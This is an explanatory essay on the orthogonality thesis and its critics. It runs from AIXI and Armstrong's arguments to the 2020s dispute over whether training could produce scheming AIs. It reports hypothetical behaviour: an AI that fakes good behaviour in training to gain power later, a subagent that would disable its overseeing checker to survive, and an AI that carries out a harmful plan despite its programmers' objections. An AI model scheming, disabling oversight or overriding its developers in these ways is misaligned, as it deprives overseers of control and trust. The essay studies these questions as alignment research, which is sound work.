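Nobody can run AIXI, whichever version of the goal it has. Hutter calls it "only limit-computable", meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has. A bounded version, AIXI-tl, limits both the length l of the programs and their running time t. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2ˡ (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). For programs of only 100 bits, 2ˡ is already more than 10³⁰.

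Rougher approximations do run, and by 2012 one of them, a program called MC-AIXI-CTW, had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and Pacman by trial and error, without a programmer supplying the rules. The same agent learned each game, and the rewards determined what it tried to do. The program is a working example of one learner with many possible tasks, although the games are small.

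The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent also needs some qualification. The usual measure here, the Legg–Hutter score, is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as *From AGI to ASI* explains, and the score is itself uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that with a bad choice of initial weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally, though building in more exploration can help.

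Even so, AIXI is a good counterexample to the view that enough knowledge would lead every possible agent to the same moral ends, because better predictions never change what it maximizes. But AIXI is defined as having unlimited computing power, and efficient agents might face restrictions that it doesn't.

### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, used AIXI in a detailed defence of the thesis in 2013, written mainly for philosophers. In an online draft from the previous year, *General purpose intelligence*, he says the paper will have succeeded if people who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality start arguing for that assumption.

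Armstrong begins the published version, *General Purpose Intelligence*, by admitting that the thesis is literally false. Besides a case like Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, he mentions goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check, which would leave an agent unable to function on any reasonable scale. He therefore claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

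Like Bostrom, he uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals. By his informal definition, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. An agent could meet both definitions even if its goals and knowledge were thoroughly mixed together, so the thesis as he states it does not depend on agents having a separate, replaceable goal.

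His arguments for the thesis often use a design with a replaceable goal. He starts with AIXI, which will pursue whatever reward signal someone connects to it. As an alternative, he describes a vast computer outside the universe that calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside. The computer does all the predicting and the agent holds the goal, which is how a planner divides the work.

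Since neither could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines giving such a super-agent the job of designing an AI that could. If the super-agent has goal G and succeeds in building an efficient real-world AI that serves G, then an efficient agent with goal G is possible, even though its designer is not. This is valid, but it depends almost entirely on whether the super-agent would succeed. With unlimited intelligence, it would succeed unless the limits on real computers rule out an efficient agent for G, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

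Armstrong then argues that, for at least one goal G, a critic would have to accept that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient AI to pursue G, that no evolutionary pressure could produce such an AI, and that a human society with great resources and a strong desire to achieve G could not achieve it. He says the last claim runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

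The items about training and evolution suggest a way to defend the thesis without a replaceable goal. If developers could train a new system from scratch for each goal, the thesis would be true even if no system could take on another's goal. But Armstrong gives no evidence about what training can produce. He relies on the denial of the thesis sounding extreme, and it sounds much less extreme for an obscure goal than for one that people already know how to pursue.

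### Agents that nobody built around a utility function

For AIs of roughly human ability, Armstrong starts with those whose programmers give them a utility function. He calls the thesis "trivially true" of such an AI, because its programmers could put in any other function instead. The *General purpose intelligence* draft describes this kind of utility function as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". Armstrong distinguishes it from a utility function that only describes an agent's preferences.

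He then concedes that many possible designs, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans, are not like this. For the rest of the paper, he assumes agents do not have clear and separate utility functions. This concession is easy to overlook in later disputes about whether defenders of the thesis had considered learned systems.

His first argument for these harder cases is the range of human motives, from saints to serial killers. If any human has ever had a certain goal, he reasons, people who can build human-level AI could build one with a similar goal. This clearly follows if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain, and such a copy doesn't need a detachable planner. Developers might then make the goals more extreme by rewarding a copied saint for more saintly behaviour, or by running societies of AIs under unusual social pressures. These methods change an agent's goals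 by giving it new experiences, so they don't need a goal slot either.

But they would mostly reach human goals and extensions of them. To get to paperclips, Armstrong suggests surgery on the goals of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives, replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". This assumes that the worker's skills would serve the new goal as well as the old one. Someone who has spent years learning about clinics and famine relief might know well how to save lives but have little idea how to run a wire factory. Armstrong acknowledges that the surgery is more speculative.

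The next argument starts from the fact that people can pursue almost anything as a means. With a gun to your head, you might work hard at filling in forms or walking someone's dogs, and the gun would not make you less intelligent. Armstrong proposes an AI with two parts that play the roles of gunman and victim. The first part checks whether the AI is making progress towards G and punishes or erases the second if it isn't. The second is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else.

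The checking part is a goal slot because a programmer could have it check for something else, though it must be able to measure G. The rest of the system must be able to pursue whatever goal is being checked, so it is a general planner, perhaps with a neural network inside. Human beings are good evidence that such flexibility is possible without hand-written logic, but weaker evidence that the combined system would have G as a *final* goal. The threatened part still wants only to survive, and would presumably disable the checker if it could. Armstrong answers that a human-like agent would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathize with their captors, making the threat unnecessary.

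He also suggests that developers could flip a few bits at random and then use evolution to restore the lost ability, build an agent whose only aim is to frustrate another agent, or combine two agents and let them negotiate a joint goal. Random changes do not depend on a goal slot, but developers could not reliably use them to give an agent a chosen goal.

### Superhuman agents and the oracle

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it concerns superhuman AI. Such a system would emerge from some process, perhaps repeated self-improvement, and that process might be unable to produce systems with large parts of the range of goals. He describes two ways the thesis could fail. Under "incompleteness", no superintelligence designed by us could have goals from certain large categories. Under "convergence", all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals.

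His case against convergence is that designers who saw it coming would try to prevent it, because they would achieve less of what they want if the AI ended up with different goals from theirs. For convergence to happen, all of them would have to fail, including those who had planned for it. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, since some goals might be out of reach in practice even though they are possible in theory. The admission matters because incompleteness alone would be enough to refute the thesis.

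The oracle argument is meant to deal with both. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If people can build one, they can connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI asks the oracle what different actions would lead to and takes the action that best serves G. Together the two machines make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who says that no such agent can exist must therefore say that oracles can't exist either.

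The oracle corresponds to the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, and the human-level AI to the utilities. Of all Armstrong's arguments for designs without a separate utility function, this one depends most on a detachable planner, although the oracle could be a neural network that nobody understands. The argument also overlooks that a planner has to find good actions as well as predict the results of the ones it considers. A human-level AI might never think to ask about the best plan. The AI could instead ask the oracle which plan would best achieve G, but then the oracle must be able to search for plans to achieve any goal, and the argument was meant to settle whether a superintelligence could do that.

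Armstrong replies that any superintelligence must already be able to look ahead, predict consequences and choose among actions. He says it would be odd if an AI could use that general skill for some goals but automatically lost it for others. This is persuasive if planning is one general skill, but a system whose ability consists of many habits, each suited to the goals it had while learning, would probably lose some of that ability when given a new goal.

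His last proposals would get useful work out of an AI without changing its goals. A large committee of human-level AIs could check every action a superintelligence takes, or the superintelligence's owners could promise it something it values in return for a day's work towards G, then turn it off and start another copy. These methods need no goal slot, and they would show that people could use a superintelligence for nearly any purpose. But working towards G under these conditions would not make G the AI's final goal.

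### The weak and strong forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky separates two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal that is computationally feasible to achieve, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and that wanting the goal adds no difficulty beyond the problem of achieving it.

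He argues for both by imagining that aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. They would keep eating, because starving would reduce the number of paperclips. Both questions are factual, and their answers don't depend on why anyone is asking. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and answer them at least as well.

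The thesis does not cover agents with infeasible goals. No payment would enable people to make the number of apples on a table odd and even at once, or to control a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe.

The alien offer is a better argument than AIXI in that it starts from real minds with limited computing power. But the people in the story have other reasons to stay sane, learn about the world and keep working, and the argument assumes that a paperclip-maker could replace all those reasons with calculations about paperclips. Yudkowsky allows that it might not be able to. He would count it as evidence against the strong form if an agent had to be defective to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless, or if it had special trouble ensuring that it would keep pursuing that goal.

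He also admits that AIXI-tl could not easily be made to care about diamonds. Its goal has to be a direct function of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it can aim at the appearance of diamonds but not at diamonds themselves. In Wyeth and Hutter's more general version, utility still depends on the agent's actions and observations. Two worlds that always look the same to the agent get the same utility, even if one contains real diamonds and the other a perfect illusion of them.

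As Yudkowsky points out, this does not refute a thesis that requires only "at least one possible agent" for each goal. But it means AIXI-tl cannot be the single design that provides an agent for every goal. The Arbital page refers to other formulas for agents whose utility function can be chosen freely, but the simplest of these describe agents that are larger than their environments and cannot modify themselves. By early 2017, work on agents that do reason about themselves had produced designs whose computing time grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the statements they considered.

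Yudkowsky's reply to one objection depends on designs with a replaceable goal. A sceptic might object that if the enormous number of possible minds is evidence that some of them want paperclips, it is equally good evidence that some brilliant ones believe 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky accepts that the number of possible minds alone supports at best an "ultraweak" form of the thesis. He replies that people can write down agents that work well whatever utility function they are given, but nobody has a design that works well whatever answer to 2 + 2 it is given.

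Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, doubted that such designs justified much confidence in the strong form. Readers could record on the page how likely they thought the thesis was, and Christiano (2015) commented that their confidence surprised him. He asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a stupid search on an enormous computer or also had to be efficient. If it had to be efficient, he thought 99% confidence was "clearly crazy".

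Yudkowsky proposed asking whether a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano replied that 99% confidence was too high even for the claim that it could be half as efficient, though he would call that claim "very likely". The only robust argument he saw was that agents with unlimited resources can probably have any goal, which does not address efficiency. He also thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be an exception.

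A small inefficiency might not matter much. In a toy model by Christiano, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies at random by a typical factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive one. A much larger handicap would matter more, and Christiano warned that a method people casually describe as 10% as effective as another may be only 0.0001% as effective.

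### Whether the practical routes allow a free choice

The objection that has held up best came in 2012, before Armstrong's paper appeared. In a very short post on the forum LessWrong, *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, Armstrong (2012) pointed out that if every superintelligence must converge on a true morality, its creators cannot prevent this, so it is uncontrollable. The commenter JGWeissman thought that people who believe in convergence would gladly accept this. Armstrong replied that he had in mind moral realists who doubt that AI could be very powerful.

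Yudkowsky also argued in the comments that anyone who believes in convergence must think it "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by criterion X, for every X except one. Such a system is a planner with a replaceable goal. Armstrong agreed, and said that his paper would call the convergence view "no Oracle, no general planning".

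Wei Dai, another participant, replied that the idea seems less absurd given how people might really build a superintelligence. Suppose the only practical way is to evolve one, or to copy the smartest available humans and let them modify themselves. Suppose also that general planners and oracles cannot compete with humans until somebody already has a superintelligence to help. The feasible routes would then severely restrict the possible goals, even though a planner for any goal remained possible in theory.

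This scenario is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, as Wei Dai recognized, but it conflicts with Armstrong's later claim that there is extremely little constraint on the goals of superintelligences that people could build. The oracle argument can't rule out the scenario, because nobody in it can build an oracle first. Whether the scenario is realistic depends on which methods of building AI succeed and what goals they produce.

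Wei Dai also asked whom the defenders were arguing against, since he doubted that any AI researcher thought arbitrary goals were impossible even with unlimited computing power. Armstrong's 2013 paper names some opponents, including A. Kornai, who takes up the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. So some people do reject the weak form of the thesis, but they are mainly people who think that reason itself leads to morality.

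A participant called private_messaging argued that the planner in Yudkowsky's comment, which generates actions and tests them, would achieve very little for each unit of computation. He said that even with 10⁴⁰ operations a second, such a system would be worse than a cat at many tasks. Arithmetic supports the general point. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps, and a machine that tested a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

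Practical planners such as STRIPS avoid much of this by working backwards from the goal or by using rules about which actions are promising. But working backwards is far easier for some goals than for others, as private_messaging noted. This weakens the inference that a planner with one general procedure will be equally competent at every goal, because much of a good planner's competence may consist of shortcuts that suit particular goals. It does not refute the strong form, which allows for difficulty that belongs to the goal itself.

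### From possible to likely

In a later comment under Armstrong's post, TheAncientGeek objected that versions of the thesis that only assert a possibility can't support the argument that AI is dangerous. That argument has several steps, and each needs a probability that is not negligible. Otherwise it resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gives in to a stranger's absurd threat because the threatened harm is enormous. Suppose that a disaster requires people to build a superintelligence, the superintelligence to have a harmful goal, and everyone to fail to stop it. The probability of disaster is then the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given the steps before it. A proof that harmful goals are possible shows only that the second probability need not be zero.

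A commenter on the Arbital page made a related charge, that people can read the thesis as "true-but-useless" when they defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they rely on it, and may not notice the switch. Later critics have developed this into a distinction between three claims:

- High intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will have harmful goals.
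- Intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated, so an AI is very unlikely to have goals that are compatible with human life.

Critics say that Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the first claim, but that readers come away believing the second or the third. The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean either that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal.

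Suppose a delivery firm installs the three-room planner in a thousand robots, and its customers only ever want parcels in A or C. Each robot could accept 4,095 goals, but 4,093 of them never come up. Likewise, developers who strongly prefer AIs that people can live with might produce mostly such AIs, even if their methods would work equally well for other goals. Or they might fail because they could not specify or instil the goals they wanted. A proof that some agent exists for every goal does not show which outcome is more likely.

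One reply is that the thesis was never meant to establish the probability of harm. Armstrong says its relevance for designers is mainly limited to a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they need to work carefully on the goals themselves. To support this warning, defenders only need to refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically be good. They can then base the probability of harm on other premises, such as the difficulty of specifying what people value and the usefulness of power for almost any final goal.

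Yudkowsky also distinguishes the thesis from what he calls "implementation dependence", the claim that the methods available to human developers could produce both AIs that share human values and AIs that don't. On the Arbital page, he describes this claim as the core of the policy argument. It is still about what could happen, but it concerns methods that people might really use, so AIXI does little to establish it. It would be false if Wei Dai's scenario held and the only practical route always led to goals of one kind.

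Some defenders go further and argue that an AI would probably have a harmful goal because harmful goals vastly outnumber good ones. That conclusion depends on how the process that creates an AI selects its goal, and we can't infer that from a design that accepts every goal equally.

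## The case that the arguments generalized from hand-built designs

In GPS and STRIPS, people wrote the goal and the knowledge separately, so they could easily change either one alone. A learning system may acquire both from the same experience. Several critics have argued that writers on AI risk overlooked this difference and drew conclusions about a kind of machine that nobody is likely to build.

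### Loosemore's two kinds of machine

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) examines stories in which a harmless-sounding goal leads an AI to do something terrible. In the title story, an AI meant to maximize human happiness puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. In another, which Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard had debated since 2006, an AI learns from pictures to recognize smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

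Loosemore thinks people find these stories credible because they picture a design he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Its knowledge consists of symbols that stand for things in the world. Logical rules combine the symbols into statements, each with some degree of truth, and derive new statements from old ones. These symbols and rules form the system's core, and every symbol in it must have a clear meaning of its own. A neural network may supply the core with information, such as what a camera sees, but it can't be the core.

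A separate module manages the goals. It contains goal statements written in the same notation as the knowledge, procedures for breaking them into subgoals, and an expected utility function. Loosemore traces this module to Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis, which makes it a descendant of GPS. Apart from the utility function, STRIPS fits his description closely.

His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which a very large number of simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A single unit may have no clear meaning. As a simplified example, a robot might have two units, "deliver now" and "wait". A customer's request supports "deliver now" with a strength of 3, a wet floor supports "wait" with a strength of 1, and the two units oppose each other with a strength of 5. The robot settles on the combination with the highest total. If the customer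 then tells it to hold on, support for "wait" rises by 3.

| Units switched on | Total before the call | Total after the call |
|---|---|---|
| deliver now | 3 | 3 |
| wait | 1 | 4 |
| both | −1 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The robot delivers the parcel in the first case and waits in the second. No line in the robot's design specifies a goal. The link from the request to "deliver now" is partly a belief about what requests mean and partly a motive to act on them. Someone could still find and change that link when there are only four, but there may be no such link among millions of units that mean nothing by themselves.

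Loosemore expects a swarm system's goals to use the same mechanism as its thinking. Its motives would then depend on a great deal of context, and no single statement could make it go badly wrong. It would act on the same notion of happiness that it uses to understand people. A later defender of his argument compared the logical design, whose goals are separated from the knowledge that could correct them, to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button. Engineers could build such a car, but it would take extra work and they would have no reason to do it.

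Loosemore counts about seven billion swarm systems with general intelligence, all of them human beings, and zero logical systems. This is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't need the logical design, provided he is right about how brains work. It is weaker evidence that swarm systems are safe, because some people have had terrible goals and an AI might not start with human drives.

He also offers little evidence that the writers he criticizes had logical AI in mind. He infers it from the behaviour they predict. But Omohundro included neural networks among the designs he discussed, and the smiley-face AI gets its goal from a neural network.

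### Whether the stories need an infallible reasoner

Loosemore's paper centres on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI built on this doctrine can't consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions may be wrong, however strong the evidence. Loosemore argues that any competent AI would know that its abstract symbols have blurred meanings, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short, perhaps at a point that changes the answer. The AI in the stories would therefore know that it is fallible but act as if it were not. He says his objection doesn't assume that the AI shares human values, because the fault is a contradiction inside the AI. He predicts that such a system would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm system.

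Readers who defended Yudkowsky replied that nobody assumes an infallible reasoner. The AI in the story listens to the protests, believes them and understands that its programmers made a mistake. It carries on because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

The expected-utility formula makes this reply precise. Suppose the drip has an expected utility of 0.9 and the best other plan has 0.6. The programmers object, and the AI's probability that they dislike the drip rises from 20% to 99%. Unless their dislike is likely to change the outcomes that the utility function counts, both expected utilities stay the same and the AI goes ahead with the drip. If its utility function referred to what the programmers meant, as in Bostrom's example of the sealed envelope, the same protest could lead it to choose a different plan.

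Loosemore answered that Omohundro had accepted the doctrine when they talked at the workshop where he presented the paper. He also gave a different account of it, in which the AI knows that its plan conflicts with everything it has learned about the goal's purpose, but its design forces it to go ahead anyway. Another participant pointed out that this is a new claim. An AI that sees the conflict and proceeds may be making no error of reasoning, unlike one that can't doubt its conclusions. A third suggested that Loosemore's real target was "goal infallibility", the assumption that an AI never treats its final goal as something it could be wrong about.

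The objection is stronger in this second form, because whether an AI can question its goal depends on how it is built. Loosemore added that a planner prone to such literal readings would go wrong constantly during development and would never learn enough to outwit anyone. That doesn't follow for a system like STRIPS, which plans equally well when its goal leaves out something the user cares about. The claim is more plausible for a system that uses the same concepts for its goals and its general knowledge, since a gross misunderstanding of happiness would probably cause it trouble elsewhere too.

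The participants also disagreed about whether every AI must have a fixed goal at some level. One argued that if an AI can change its mind about what to value, the process by which it does so contains its real values. His opponent replied that running a program's code may inevitably make it crash, but nobody would conclude that the program had been trying to crash. All programs follow their code, including those that have no consistent goal.

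### A goal for a machine that learns everything else

A reader made a milder version of the objection in an online discussion of the theory that the brain is a universal learning machine, a general-purpose system that learns most of its abilities from experience. The reader suggested that the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle but false in practice, because nobody could directly program a goal such as "maximize paperclips" into such a machine.

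The reader also doubted that a paperclip maximizer would be intelligent. In the reader's example, someone who has made 100 billion statements to it, all almost certainly true, says that it would be good for it to stop making paperclips. The reader thought an intelligent machine should believe this and stop, but admitted that it might instead find the remark absurd.

The theory's author agreed that programmers could not write such a goal in directly and would have to give the machine a rough initial utility function, then train it in just the right way. He still thought the thesis was probably mostly true, because evolution had roughly instilled "be fruitful and multiply" in humans and a similar process could presumably instil "be fruitful and multiply paperclips".

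He thought it unlikely that anyone would create a paperclip maximizer by accident. A paperclip seems simple because people already have the concept, but a machine that has learned nothing yet has no such concept for a programmer to refer to. He worried more about goals that programmers can define before the machine learns anything, such as gaining knowledge or keeping as many future options open as possible, which could make a machine very dangerous.

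This counts against Bostrom's claim that simple goals such as counting grains of sand would be easier to instil than human-like ones, since the simplicity of a goal depends on the concepts available for stating it. The worry about bad goals remains. Another participant had noticed that machine-learning researchers tended to dismiss the paperclip example as soon as they heard that someone "programmed" the goal. He thought they were right about the programming but that most of the standard arguments would hold without it, and he wanted someone to write a paper showing this.

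### Goal slots and inner objectives

By the 2020s the debate had moved to large neural networks, which developers train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors or increase its reward. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether this process might produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

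Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the main reasons for expecting schemers. They quote Carlsmith's description of how some people talk about such systems, as if each had a "goal-achieving engine" that is "cleanly separable" from its "goal slot". In this picture, changing the contents of the slot would at once redirect the engine to the new goal. A planner like STRIPS has this layout.

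Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in explaining what an AI does. On the opposing view, "goal reductionism", an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and its "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. Suppose a trained robot usually brings parcels to room C. A realist would say it does so because it has the goal of getting parcels there. A reductionist would say it has learned habits such as turning left at one door and picking up brown boxes, and that "it wants parcels in C" is our description of the pattern.

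They favour reductionism, partly because an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation. This is a weak reason, because the same is true of STRIPS, where the goal line plainly helps to cause the behaviour. Their other reason is that networks usually perform better when trained as a whole for a task than when assembled from reusable parts, and that a fully separate goal takes extra resources to maintain, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued.

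They then argue that a goal stored inside a system need not be the goal of the system. Their example is a program that plans operations for a hospital. A language model generates N plans. A classifier, trained on past plans that did or did not lead to malpractice lawsuits, scores each plan's risk of a lawsuit, and the program chooses the plan with the lowest score. The program has an explicit objective and a search procedure, much as a symbolic planner does.

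With a small N, the program will choose a fairly ordinary plan, because the language model mostly suggests ordinary plans. With an enormous N, Belrose and Pope expect it to choose a strange one. The classifier has only learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the past, so the lowest scores would go to plans that exaggerate those features. Such a plan might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope do not expect the program to pursue low lawsuit risk by any means available, such as blackmailing the hospital administrator into cancelling all surgery.

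The example shows that a system with an objective inside it won't necessarily pursue that objective cleverly. But the program's search is unusually crude, and the program has no way to predict what a plan would lead to. If it had an accurate world model and used it to predict lawsuits, cancelling all surgery would score very well. That would be a bad outcome, even though the program hadn't schemed against anyone. In a footnote, Belrose and Pope accept that real inner search would be less simple, but argue that any additional machinery would only push the system's behaviour further from its inner objective. They don't explain why a better world model would have this effect.

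Belrose and Pope also compare goal realists to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection could not have produced frogs that aim at flies rather than at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, both sorts of frog catch the same number. A reductionist holds that there is no further fact about which one the frog is aiming at. On this view, evolution and SGD have the easier task of producing systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One commenter replied with the example of South Korea, where the birth rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Natural selection shaped human behaviour in conditions where that behaviour led to many children, and those conditions have changed.

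### Counting the possible goals

The goal slot matters to this dispute because it makes it seem reasonable to judge how likely training is to produce a schemer by counting possible goals. According to this argument, an AI that behaves well in training for its own sake must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be helpful would serve nearly all of them. Many more goals would therefore make an AI a schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

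If a planner can take any goal and plans equally well for all of them, a thousand different goals could all produce the same good behaviour in training. That behaviour would not be evidence for any one of these goals over the others. Someone who treats them as equally likely will give the intended goal a probability of one in a thousand.

Carlsmith did not fully endorse this "strict" version, because SGD might favour one kind of model over another. He relied more on a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid them all. He admitted that this argument was not especially principled.

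Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to questions it has never seen, while one that has only memorized its training examples can give any answers to them. More possible networks therefore memorize than generalize, so we should expect training to produce networks that memorize.

Their test case is an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 of these pairs, which leaves the answers to the other 99,999,008 open. Each of those answers could be any of the 19,999 sums, so the number of functions with a perfect training score is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits.

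Almost none of these functions can add. Fewer than one in N of them would get even half of all the remaining problems right, where N has more than 184 million digits. Yet networks trained on this task learn to answer new problems. Larger networks usually generalize better, even though they can represent more functions, most of them useless.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for mistakes on a separate set of examples, which produced networks with nearly perfect training scores that did no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close, in the space of possible networks, to the ones that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while nearby networks scored below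 53%. SGD evidently does not pick at random among the functions that fit its training data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to land equally often on each face. If we applied it to all the positions in which a die might come to rest, we would expect many dice to end up balanced on a corner.

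Defenders can answer the parody by positing a goal slot. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If the slot determines the behaviour, defenders may treat goals as equally likely without treating all patterns of behaviour as equally likely, so the parody no longer has the same form as the original argument. Belrose and Pope attack goal realism to block this reply. They later described that part of their essay as an argument in the alternative, for readers still willing to rely on some form of indifference.

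### Turner's version

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had read a draft of the essay. His *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) repeats the parody but finds a different fault in the counting argument. He thinks it counts functions when it should count the settings of a network's internal numbers that produce each function, since one function may have vastly more settings than another. Repairing the argument would require estimating how much of the space of settings leads to scheming, and Turner thinks nobody understands networks well enough to do that.

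Turner's conclusion is narrower than his title. He says counting arguments provide almost no evidence that a language model will become a schemer if developers first train it to predict text and then adjust it lightly using people's ratings of its answers. He doesn't claim alignment is easy, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a commenter described a system trained for a very long time to achieve outcomes in rich environments, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea". He also remained worried about people turning models into agents and assigning them large projects.

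Turner blames older texts for much of the confusion. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize its reward signal. In modern methods, according to Turner, the reward mainly controls how strongly each training example changes the network, and the network need not end up with reward as its goal. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but it doesn't follow that a trained network will. Turner considers humans the best evidence for the opposing view, since our brains learn by reinforcement and we often care about something close to the reward.

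### Replies to the parody

Turner reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher known for work on deceptive AI, agreed that counting functions isn't valid. Hubinger said his own arguments had always counted something else, such as network settings or computer programs. Other defenders called the parody a straw man, because serious versions of the argument discuss the complexity of goals and the number of bits needed to specify them.

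The result of a counting argument can depend on whether one counts functions or files, as an example adapted from one commenter shows. Suppose a file has room for 1,000 bits. A table of the training answers takes up 500, and the other 500 determine what the program does with new questions, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰ files that memorize. A short program for the general rule takes 100 bits, including an instruction to ignore whatever comes after it. The other 900 bits can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ files contain the rule. Functions that memorize outnumber the general rule by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, but files containing the rule outnumber files that memorize by 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1. Counting therefore need not imply that networks will fail to generalize, and the parody does not refute every counting argument.

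The charge that nobody held the cruder version is less convincing. In an earlier talk, Hubinger introduced a counting argument by asking how many models there are in each class, and said schemers are numerous because they "can care about anything in the world at all". The essay's defenders took this as an appeal to numbers, though Hubinger's supporters pointed out that the talk also discussed how many bits each kind of model needs.

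Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, gave a version that weights goals by simplicity. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, he compares a specification that reads "The goal is helpfulness" with a shorter one that reads only "The goal is". The second would take its goal from whatever random bits came next in memory, and most random goals are not helpfulness. Training would not remove the bad goals, because a schemer with any goal would answer the training questions correctly. Byrnes grants that the argument is weak for systems that cannot scheme, and that the extra computation scheming needs counts somewhat against the argument.

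His example assumes a goal slot, since its engine must work with whatever bits come after the word "is". A commenter who called the parody a straw man acknowledged this. He thought there were good arguments for a serious probability of scheming given a fixed goal slot and a suitable overall design, and he had more sympathy for the attack on goal realism than for the parody. The attack on counting and the attack on the slot therefore support each other more than the essay suggests, because the best repaired versions of the count rely most on the slot.

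Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we were wrong to expect a film, but we have learned little about his taste in food. Carlsmith likewise thinks we shouldn't dismiss a count of goals because a count failed to predict generalization, and that we would need evidence that SGD disfavours schemers in particular.

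Belrose and Pope very briefly offer two reasons to think that networks are unlikely to become schemers. They say that networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly once it sees a chance to escape. They also argue that scheming requires chains of reasoning that would be difficult for networks to carry out. Carlsmith replied that evidence of this sort, if it holds up, would matter far more than the merits of counting arguments.

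He also objected that the essay leaves out two important arguments for scheming, both about the path that training takes. The first, which *Scheming AIs* discusses, is that SGD may happen to give the model an ambitious long-term goal at some stage, and the model may then realize that scheming would serve that goal. The second is that once a model has goals, the smallest change that would earn it the highest reward may be one that makes it a schemer. Both arguments rely partly on the variety of goals that could lead to scheming, but neither is just a count of those goals, and the parody does not answer them. But both assume that the model has goals in a fairly strong sense, so goal reductionism would still be a problem for them.

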